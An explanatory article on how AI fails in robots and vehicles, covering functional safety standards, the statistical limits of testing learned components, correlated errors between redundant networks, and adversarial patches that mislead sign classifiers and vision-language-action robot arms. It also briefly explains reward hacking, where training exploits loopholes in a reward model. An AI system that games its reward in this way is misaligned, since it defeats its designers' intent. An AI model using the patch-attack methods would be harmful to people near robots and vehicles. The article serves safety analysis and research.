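# How AI fails in robots and vehicles: adversarial attacks on perception, reward hacking and out-of-distribution errors

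## How do robots learn to see and act, and how are machines traditionally made safe?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response to them. In a conventional industrial robot, engineers write the rules that connect sensing to movement. Many newer robots, and practically all self-driving cars, also contain learned components, which are parts of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Training lets a machine recognise a pedestrian or fold a shirt, tasks that nobody has managed to program well with hand-written rules. But it also allows failures in which every part works as built. An attacker can craft an input that causes the component to make a mistake, the training can reward the wrong behaviour, or the machine can encounter conditions that differ from its training data. Engineers developed their main safety methods for machines made of motors,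 relays and hand-written programs.

### One cycle of a robot

Suppose a robot arm on a workbench has to put a cup into a bin. A camera provides an image as a grid of a few million numbers, and sensors in the joints measure their angles. Perception software turns the image into a description of the scene, including where the cup and bin are and that the cup is upright. Planning software picks a path that brings the gripper to the cup without hitting the bin. Control software converts the path into motor currents, often hundreds of times a second, and corrects any joint that lags behind. After the arm moves, the camera provides a new image, showing the arm in its new position and perhaps a cup that the gripper has nudged.

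Because of that last step, a robot's mistake changes the scene its next cycle starts from, whereas a program that tags photographs can get one picture wrong without affecting the next.

A modular self-driving vehicle divides driving among separate programs. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) feed a perception module, which outputs a list of objects, such as a cyclist 22 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second. A prediction module estimates where each object will be in a few seconds, a planner chooses a trajectory, and a controller works the steering and brakes. Perception is almost always learned, and prediction usually is. Planners mix hand-written rules with learned parts, and controllers remain mostly conventional. Engineers can inspect the list of objects, but it is also all that the planner receives. If perception omits the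 cyclist, even a flawless planner can steer the vehicle into them.

An arm driven by a vision-language-action model (VLA) usually has no such list. A VLA is a policy, meaning a function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

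where $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction ("put the cup in the bin"), $q_t$ for the robot's own joint positions, and $A_t$ for a "chunk" of the next $H$ actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual interior. A visual encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, a large language model combines these with the instruction and the joint positions, and an action decoder produces the motor commands. Developers normally start from a vision-language model that has already trained on web images and text, so that its knowledge of cups carries over to the arm.

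The timing matters for safety because a robot can act on outdated images. Current models output 10 to 50 future actions per call, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), and π0, a well-known VLA, runs once every half second. Since π0 can command an arm up to 50 times a second, it may send about 25 movements based on one set of images. If somebody moves the cup in the meantime, the arm keeps moving towards where the cup was.

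Most VLAs also work from the current images alone. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. Some designs do keep a readable intermediate step, where one model writes out a subtask or draws a path and a separately trained policy carries it out.

### How training sets the behaviour

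Perception modules mostly come from supervised learning. People label a large set of images, marking every cyclist and every lane line. The model, a function $f$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$ called parameters, makes a prediction for each image $x_i$. A loss function $L$ measures how far the prediction lies from the label $y_i$, and training changes the parameters in many small steps to bring the average loss down:

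$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The sum covers only the $N$ collected images, so good performance on other images depends on their resembling the collected ones.

Imitation learning uses much the same math to teach movement. A person steers the arm through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records everything. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes each recording as containing images, a sequence of actions and an instruction. The model learns to predict the actions from the images and the instruction. The amount of data varies widely. In the survey by Kadam and Parsa, a 2023 method called ACT learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, while π0 trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A well-known weakness is that errors compound. A small slip puts the arm in a position that no demonstrator reached, where the model's predictions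 are worse, so the next slip is larger. Predicting actions in chunks reduces the problem because the model makes fewer separate predictions per task.

Reinforcement learning needs no correct answers to copy. The robot tries something, a reward function (a formula or model that scores behaviour) returns a number, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scores higher. Formally, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward,

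$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A walking robot might earn points for forward speed and lose them for wasted energy and for falling. Developers do much of this in simulation, where a fall costs nothing.

Reinforcement learning on real robot arms has become practical only recently. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts. It also trains a model to estimate how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

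Developers often combine these methods in one machine. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. With any combination of methods, the resulting behaviour is stored in those parameters, so no engineer can point to the line of code that makes the arm slow down near a hand.

### The methods of functional safety

Safety engineers give the words "hazard", "fault" and "failure" strict meanings. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy arm swinging through a space where people work. A fault is a defect, such as a relay whose contacts have welded together. A failure is the loss of a function, as when someone presses the stop button and the arm keeps moving. A fault can exist for months without causing a failure, because the welded relay does no harm until it has to open.

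The encyclopaedia of the International Labour Organization (ILO) divides the causes of failure into two groups. Random hardware failures come from wear and tear. Identical relays fail at different times, so engineers can estimate a failure rate statistically. Systematic faults are mistakes in specification or design that make a system fail whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs. Every copy of a program with such a mistake will fail on the same input, so a spare copy gives no protection.

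Systematic faults are at least as common as random hardware failures. A slide overview from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2022), cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, 44% of which were caused primarily by the specification. More than 60% of the failures were built in before the system entered service. The sample is small, but it fits the IEC's own history of the field, in which designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures and had to look harder at design as systems became more complex.

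Engineers use two techniques to look for possible failures. Failure mode and effects analysis works from the bottom up, with engineers listing every part, every way it can fail, and what each failure would do to the machine. A fault tree works from the top down, starting with an event to avoid, such as "the arm moves while a person is inside the cage", and breaking it into causes. If any one of several causes is enough, the tree has an OR gate, and small probabilities roughly add. If all of them must occur together, it has an AND gate, and the probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent. Redundancy, which means installing more parts than the function needs, adds AND gates to the tree.

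IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. The current edition dates from 2010, and the vote on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026). IEC's basic guide to the standard (2004) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". This includes a sensor that cuts off a motor before it overheats, but not heat-resistant insulation on the motor.

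For each safety function, the engineer uses a hazard analysis to determine what the function must do and a risk assessment to determine how reliably it must do it. The guide's example is a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by 5 mm or more must cut the motor's power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. The required reliability is safety integrity level 2.

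Safety integrity levels (SILs) are four grades of required reliability. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, tabulates them by the chance that a safety function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or constant use, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

| Level | Chance of failure when called on | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
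| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If a machine would otherwise kill someone about once in 10 years, a SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers the rate to about once in 800 years. The numbers apply to random hardware failures. The standard addresses systematic faults by prescribing written specifications, reviews, tests and control of changes, which become stricter at higher SILs.

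Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, which is based on IEC 61508, as the software company Codethink notes. The standard assigns each hazardous event an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, based on its severity, how often the driving situation occurs, and whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm. At level D, the target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

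Both standards rely heavily on the safe state, a condition that a machine can enter to end a hazard. For a factory robot, this generally means standing still. According to the technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the robot usually goes into a safe state automatically when a worker enters the guarded space. In a monitored standstill, the motors stay powered so that the robot can restart quickly, and any movement triggers an immediate stop. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has no safe state that it can reach as easily.

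### A caged arm, worked through

Suppose a fence surrounds an industrial arm on three sides, and a light curtain, a row of infrared beams, covers the fourth side, where workers load parts. The hazard is that the arm crushes a person who steps in. ISHN's *Machine safeguarding for robotics* explains that when something blocks a beam, the control circuit sends a stop signal. The safety function could require that breaking a beam cuts the motor power and applies the brakes, stopping the arm within half a second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain must be at least that far outside the arm's reach.

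The required level comes from a scoring scheme in IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508, as described in *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026). The worst outcome is death or the loss of a limb, which gives severity 4. Workers reach in more than once an hour (5 points), a dangerous movement at that moment is possible (3), and a person could only rarely get clear (3). The total is 11 points, which at severity 4 requires SIL 3, or fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

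The curtain's signal goes to a stop channel, which consists of a logic unit and a contactor, a heavy relay that cuts power to the motor. Suppose dangerous failures that the channel's self-tests miss occur at a rate $\lambda$ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 114 years. That rate is ten times the maximum for SIL 3.

So the designer adds another channel, built so that either can stop the arm alone, and technicians test and repair both once a year ($T$ = 8,760 hours). The chance that a given channel fails during a year is $\lambda T$, or about 0.0088. If the channels are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.0088 × 0.0088, roughly 0.000077, or one year in 13,000. Lundteigen's formula gives the same result per hour:

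$$\lambda^2 T \approx 8.8 \times 10^{-9}$$

A cheap duplicate has made the stop more than a hundred times as reliable. All of that gain comes from the word "independent". The contactors may come from one bad batch, or share a cabinet that overheats, or the logic units may run a program with the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, makes its absence the test of independence between layers of protection. The usual correction assumes that a share $\beta$ of failures hits both channels together:

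$$\big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2 T + \beta\lambda$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, the rate rises to 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about once in 2,000 years, and the shared causes account for 86% of it. Adding another identical channel would barely lower the rate, because in this simple model it doesn't change the term $\beta\lambda$.

The curtain is a single device ahead of both channels, so its failure rate adds to theirs. If the curtain's rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the total is 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which still meets the numerical target for SIL 3. The design also has to satisfy the standard's rules on architecture and software development.

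### Failures without a broken part

Each rate in that calculation measures how often a part stops working. A learned component can also give a wrong output while running exactly as built, and the formula does not account for such errors.

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a learned component give a wrong output. A shopper does something similar by sticking the barcode from a cheap bottle onto an expensive one. The scanner reads the barcode correctly but charges the wrong price.

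Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward function without doing what its designer intended. A child who earns a coin for every empty plate could do the same by feeding dinner to the dog.

An out-of-distribution error is a wrong output on an input that differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task. Someone who has only driven on dry roads makes this kind of mistake when they first hit black ice and brake as usual.

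## Which assumptions of safety engineering do learned components break?

The safety calculation for the caged arm relies on six assumptions that hold for relays. An engineer can write down exactly what the stop function must do. A failed stop can be traced to a part that broke, and tests can measure how often such parts break. The two channels mostly break at different times. A slightly warmer cabinet makes only a slight difference, and the relay in the cabinet is the one that passed the test. Learned components break all six assumptions, although hand-written software had already broken some of them.

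### Requirements, faults and small changes

The rotating blade in the IEC's guide has a complete requirement, which a tester can check with a ruler and a stopwatch. "Detect every pedestrian" is much less precise, because it is unclear whether it covers a person in a dinosaur costume, a child half hidden by a van, or a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Developers decide such cases by labelling images, so the training set serves as the requirement, and cases that nobody collected remain undecided.

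Mathematical proof faces the same difficulty. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler, two NASA engineers, argue that formal specification and verification are tractable only if engineers design the system to suit them. A mathematician can sometimes prove that slight changes to the pixels of one particular image won't change a network's answer. But nobody has a mathematical definition of "pedestrian" that would let them prove the answer is correct.

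A technician can repair a failed stop channel by finding the welded contact and replacing it. A detector that overlooks a cyclist has no such faulty part, because its parameters are exactly the ones that training produced and no single one is wrong. Developers usually add similar images and retrain, which may fix the miss but may also change the output on unrelated images. The gap in the data can reasonably be called a systematic fault, but failure mode and effects analysis needs a list of parts, and listing the detector's several million parameters does not help.

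Engineers also assume that a system will work between the points they test. If a motor controller works at 20 °C and at 30 °C, they expect it to work at 25 °C. This assumption can fail for a neural network, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up and change the label, even when the two images look the same to a person. Hand-written programs also change their output abruptly wherever they contain a threshold, but a programmer can list the thresholds and test both sides of each, which nobody can do for a function of several million pixel values.

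### What failure-free operation can prove

If engineers can't inspect a component in a useful way, they can run it and count failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

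If a machine runs for $n$ hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most $3/n$ per hour. The boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing with the same confidence that a machine meets that rate takes about 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for one machine running continuously. If the machine fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 470 million hours.

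The difficulty of proving very high reliability through testing predates self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One such computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They were writing about ordinary programs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also recognises that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way. For ordinary software, engineers therefore rely on written specifications, reviews and readable code. A learned component offers much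 less of this evidence, so engineers have to rely more on testing, which was already insufficient for ordinary software.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same statistics to cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles can provide some evidence about injury rates.

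Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagreed, calculating that millions of miles are typically enough, although Sweden, with its low rate of fatal crashes, would need 1.9 billion. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Kalra and Paddock's figure for a perfect record is also in the millions, and they reach billions only when they require a precise estimate.

A more serious objection is that nobody starts from total ignorance. A developer has designed, reviewed and tested the car before it reaches a public road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes its author's work with colleagues on how much driving adds to the confidence already justified by those precautions. As a simplified example, suppose a car causes either one death per billion miles or one per 10 million, and then drives 20 million miles without a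 death. An engineer who was 50% confident in the lower rate should now be 88% confident, and one who was 90% confident should now be 98.5% confident. The final confidence therefore depends heavily on evidence from before the drive, and that evidence is hard to get for a learned component.

### What fleets and simulators add

A commercial fleet can cover distances that a test programme can't. If 3,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 275 million miles in under two years. But this evidence is available only after release, and it applies only to the kinds of roads and weather the cars drove in.

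It also holds only for the software they ran. If the developer replaces the model every two months, each version covers 25 million miles. Even with no deaths, the $3/n$ formula then gives an upper bound of 12 deaths per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. An engineer can combine the miles from different versions only by arguing that the versions behave alike. That is easier to argue for a changed line of code, whose effects a programmer can trace, than for retraining, which can alter any output.

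Butler and Finelli faced the same problem with repairs, because each corrected program is strictly a new program. They used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the reliability required in aviation after 23 bugs had been removed, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the 23rd bug alone.

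In simulation, ten thousand machines running at normal speed log 300 million hours in about three and a half years, and a simulator can also run faster or stage rare events on purpose. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing could work in principle for slow systems, but point out that the tester also has to determine whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. For cars and robots, the simulator must also present situations about as often as the real world does, or its hours do not count towards $3/n$. If its programmers never thought of a mattress falling off a truck, a billion simulated hours will not include one. Simulation is therefore much better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare.

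### When someone selects the inputs

All of these calculations treat failures as if they arrived at random. Relays do fail more or less that way. A program usually gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same internal state, and Butler and Finelli explain that its failures look random only because its surroundings supply a varied stream of inputs. The failure rate therefore belongs to the program and the stream together. If $D(x)$ is the share of ordinary inputs that are $x$, and $e(x)$ is 1 where the output is wrong and 0 elsewhere, the failure probability per input is

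$$p = \sum_x D(x)\, e(x)$$

Testing on ordinary roads estimates $p$. An attacker looks for one input with $e(x) = 1$ instead of drawing from $D$, and presenting that input makes the component fail however small $p$ is. Suppose a detector errs on one image in a billion. At ten images a second, ordinary driving would produce an error about once every three years, but an attacker who finds one of those images and can put it in front of the camera can cause the error every day.

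Training can cause the same problem without an attacker. Suppose a reward model, a learned component that scores a robot's attempts, matches human judgments on 99% of ordinary attempts. Reinforcement learning then shifts the robot's policy towards whatever scores highest, including attempts from the remaining 1% that the reward model scores too highly. After enough training, the robot may mostly make these overrated attempts, and the 99% accuracy measured on ordinary attempts would no longer apply.

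In both cases, more ordinary testing doesn't help much. Doubling the test miles halves the upper bound on $p$ but gives little evidence about whether a search would find an error.

### Do separately trained networks make the same mistakes?

Programmers have tried to copy the caged arm's second stop channel in software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives one explanation, which is that some parts of a problem are difficult, so separate developers make mistakes in the same places.

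Neural networks show a similar pattern. If two of them each err with probability $p$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), then for small $p$ the chance that both err is

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\, p + p^2$$

Here $\rho$ has roughly the role that $\beta$ had for the relays. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and tiny colour photographs. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using different architectures barely changed them. Using separate training data helped more, lowering the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. An extra penalty during training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate.

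Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss about six in 10,000 if their errors had a correlation of 0.6, compared with one in a million if their errors were independent. The networks in the experiment were simple and made errors on 9% to 34% of images, so 0.6 isn't a reliable figure for a production car.

Larger detectors also share errors. Nagao and Machida (2026) tested them in a driving simulator in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. One detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. Five different detectors were all wrong on 4.4%. If each had erred independently at the 19.4% rate, the figure would be about 0.03%. Two detectors from the same YOLO family shared errors on 14.5% of objects, while one of them and a differently built detector shared errors on 7.8%.

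Detectors that use different kinds of sensor miss the same objects less often, but still more often than if their errors were independent. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from real drives. The two detectors missed the same 31.2% of objects, where independent errors would give 21.3%. Much of this overlap comes from distant objects, which are hard for either sensor. But within 10 metres both still missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 2.9%. The figures for nearby objects give a correlation of about 0.16, well below what Gottschalk and colleagues measured for networks sharing one kind of input. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a car also has single points of failure that extra sensors don't protect against, such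 as software that freezes or delays the data before the car combines it.

VLAs may have a further common cause of failure, because many developers start from the same few pretrained models. There is little direct evidence on robots. Among language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors between models from the same company and between larger models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports substantial correlations between models that share algorithms, training data or a foundation model. How much of this reflects a shared flaw is open to argument, since *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimate depends on how the analysis accounts for difficult questions and which models it compares. The answer matters for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change the danger to a pedestrian whom both channels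 miss.

Proving independence is harder than disproving it. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that a tester could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. The tester might then assume independence and claim a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for perception. In their most favourable case, proving by direct testing that a camera system is clearly safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled images, at a cost of over €1 trillion. Using two independent systems would cut that to 52 million images. A correlation of just 0.01 between them raises the number to 37 billion, and showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

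### The Warsaw accident and what is new

Systems without learned components can also fail when every part is in working order. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. The official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), found that the aircraft was serviceable. Its software let the ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift after landing, extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears each carried at least 6,300 kg or the wheels on both turned at more than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Such conditions help prevent the devices from deploying in flight.

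The pilots had heard warnings of windshear, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal, and they banked the aircraft against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The spoilers and reversers did not start to work until the left gear touched down, nine seconds later and another 755 metres on. The crew could not override the lock. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died. The investigators mainly blamed the crew for landing with a tailwind far above the limit when they could still have gone around, but counted the design as a contributing factor.

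The landing software did what its specification required. The specification used two loaded landing gears as a stand-in for "the aircraft is on the ground", but in this landing the aircraft was on the ground for nine seconds before both gears were loaded. At the 6,300 kg threshold, a small change in input also has a large effect. Sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false physical signal, is not new either. A factory worker does it by taping a magnet to a gate switch so that the robot keeps running with the gate open.

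The case for a difference of degree is strong, because incomplete specifications, shared errors and untestable failure rates all predate machine learning. Simon Burton, a safety engineer who has worked on automated driving, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people expect of an automated driving system and what engineers can specify. Burton attributes the gap partly to the complexity of the system's surroundings. A car with entirely hand-written software would have to deal with the same streets, and would probably handle them worse.

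Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has focused more on the training itself. In established practice, engineers trace each requirement to a piece of the design and then to a test. With a learned component, a data set replaces the requirement and nobody can read the design, so a reviewer has little to check. This difference in kind matters more because of Butler and Finelli's result that testing cannot establish the failure rates that aviation and industry require. Engineers' confidence in ordinary software came largely from being able to read it.

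The other substantial change is in how errors can be searched for automatically. Testers have long used programs to look for crashes in software, but a neural network is a smooth enough function that someone with access to its parameters can calculate how to change an image to make the network's answer worse. Training similarly calculates how to change a policy's parameters to increase the reward, so if the reward function has a loophole, training can produce a policy that exploits it.

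After the Warsaw crash, an engineer could read the landing rule, find the condition that had kept the spoilers from deploying, and work out what a lower threshold would do. A developer whose detector missed a cyclist can retrain it or add a hand-written guard around it, but has no such rule to correct.

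## How can a printed pattern or sign mislead a robot?

An attacker doesn't need access to a robot's software to exploit its neural network's sensitivity to small pixel changes, because a printed pattern in front of the camera changes the pixels. The arithmetic behind this sensitivity is easiest to follow in a much simpler model.

### How small changes add up

Imagine a pedestrian detector that takes 10,000 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), multiplies each value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, and adds the results to a constant $b$:

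$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

If the score $s$ is above zero, the detector reports a pedestrian. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. To hide a pedestrian, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. This lowers the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

If all the weights have size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is also 0.01, the shift is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Each pixel changes by only 1% of the range from black to white, which a person would hardly notice. But a pedestrian who scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the detector misses them.

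Random noise of the same size does far less. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2} = 0.01$$

The attacker's shift is a hundred times larger than the shift from ordinary noise. With equal weights the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the image, so for an image of a million values it would be a thousand. A detector can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise for years and still fail on a change of the same size that an attacker has calculated.

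An attacker in the street can't change every pixel, but can put up a poster. If the poster covers 5% of the image (500 pixels) and changes each of those pixels by 0.2, the shift is 500 × 0.01 × 0.2, which is again 1. A printed pattern that works this way is called an adversarial patch. People can usually see it, but may mistake it for decoration.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear account as an explanation for errors in neural networks. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights:

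$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which anyone with the network's parameters can calculate, lists how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

The approximation holds only for small changes, but a patch makes large ones. The gradient changes as the pixels do, so an attacker has to take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each, and may still not find the best pattern. The approximation also doesn't explain why a pattern calculated for one network often works on another with different parameters. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation. They altered photographs slightly so that a network gave them wrong labels, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. The new network still did far better than chance on unaltered photographs. The alterations must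 therefore have contained faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the correct label. If separate networks learn the same faint patterns, the same attack can work on all of them.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its parameters, while a black-box attack doesn't need them. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send the model many slightly different patterns and keep the changes that move the output in the desired direction, or can prepare the pattern on a similar public model and hope it works on the target too.

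### Making a pattern survive distance, angle and light

A pattern calculated for one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. Fine details blur with distance, a tilted sheet looks narrower, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. An attacker deals with this by optimising over many simulated views at once:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\Big[ L\big(f(x \oplus T(p))\big) \Big]$$

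Here $p$ is the pattern, $T$ is a random change of distance, angle and lighting, and $x$ is a random scene. The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the transformed pattern into the scene, and the score $L$ measures how close the model's output is to what the attacker wants. Suppose one pattern raises the score by 1 at two metres but lowers it by 0.5 at three metres, while another raises it by 0.6 at both distances. The first averages 0.25 and the second 0.6, so the search selects the second, even though it is weaker at two metres.

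In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. Anish Athalye and colleagues then introduced a method of optimising over transformations and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A small research network that they had trained themselves labelled it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. The network did not control the car.

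### Patches against robot arms

A sign classifier gives a separate answer for each frame, but a robot arm controlled by a VLA takes new images throughout a task and can correct an early mistake. A patch therefore has to keep disturbing the arm, which it can do if it stays in view and affects every new set of images.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measurements on a real arm in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They attacked OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA with 7 billion parameters, while it controlled an industrial arm under an overhead camera. They printed a patch 18 cm square and mounted it in the workspace, facing the camera. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. Each figure comes from 50 trials,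 so chance can't explain differences this large.

Their attack falls between white-box and black-box. The attacker needs some information from inside the model but can observe only the beginning of a run, at most 40 images in the simulated tests. The attack is optimised to shift the model's attention (the internal numbers that link words to parts of the image) away from the objects named in the instruction, and to push the arm's movement towards sharp bends. In simulation, the attack was weaker on short, tightly constrained movements, where the arm could still correct small deviations.

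The physical test did not include a harmless patch of the same size. Any unfamiliar object in view can confuse a VLA, so the calculated pattern may not have caused all of the drop. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They started with an ordinary-looking picture, the "clean patch", and used an image generator to turn it into one that still looks natural but steers the robot. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot failed its task.

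| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Clean patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Older black-box method, adapted for the test | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| New patch, black-box | 86.0% | 100% |
| New patch, white-box | 100% | 100% |

π0-FAST is a variant of π0. For OpenVLA, simply placing a harmless picture in view raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points. The older black-box method reached an attack success rate (the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect) of 42.3%, which sounds substantial until one compares it with 39.5% for the harmless picture. Both studies count every failed run as a success for the attacker, including runs that would have failed anyway.

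In simulation, the clean patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 60.5%, or by about a fifth. If it had the same relative effect on the real arm, success would have fallen from 72% to about 57% and from 58% to about 46%. The measured rates were 12% and 8%, so the calculated pattern probably caused most of the drop. This is a rough estimate, since the arm, camera and tasks were different.

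The black-box version needs about 200,000 queries to the model for each patch, which is feasible with a downloaded copy but much harder with someone else's robot. In a white-box test, larger patches were more effective. Patches covering 1% of the image had a modest effect, while those covering 2% caused failure in 77% of runs and those covering 5% caused failure in 99%.

Han and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a real Franka arm, a common research robot, whose task was to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped moving when they put the patch in the camera's view, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the behaviour, because nothing else changed. But they don't report how many trials they ran or whether the patch came from the white-box or the black-box method, so the demonstration gives no success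 rate for either.

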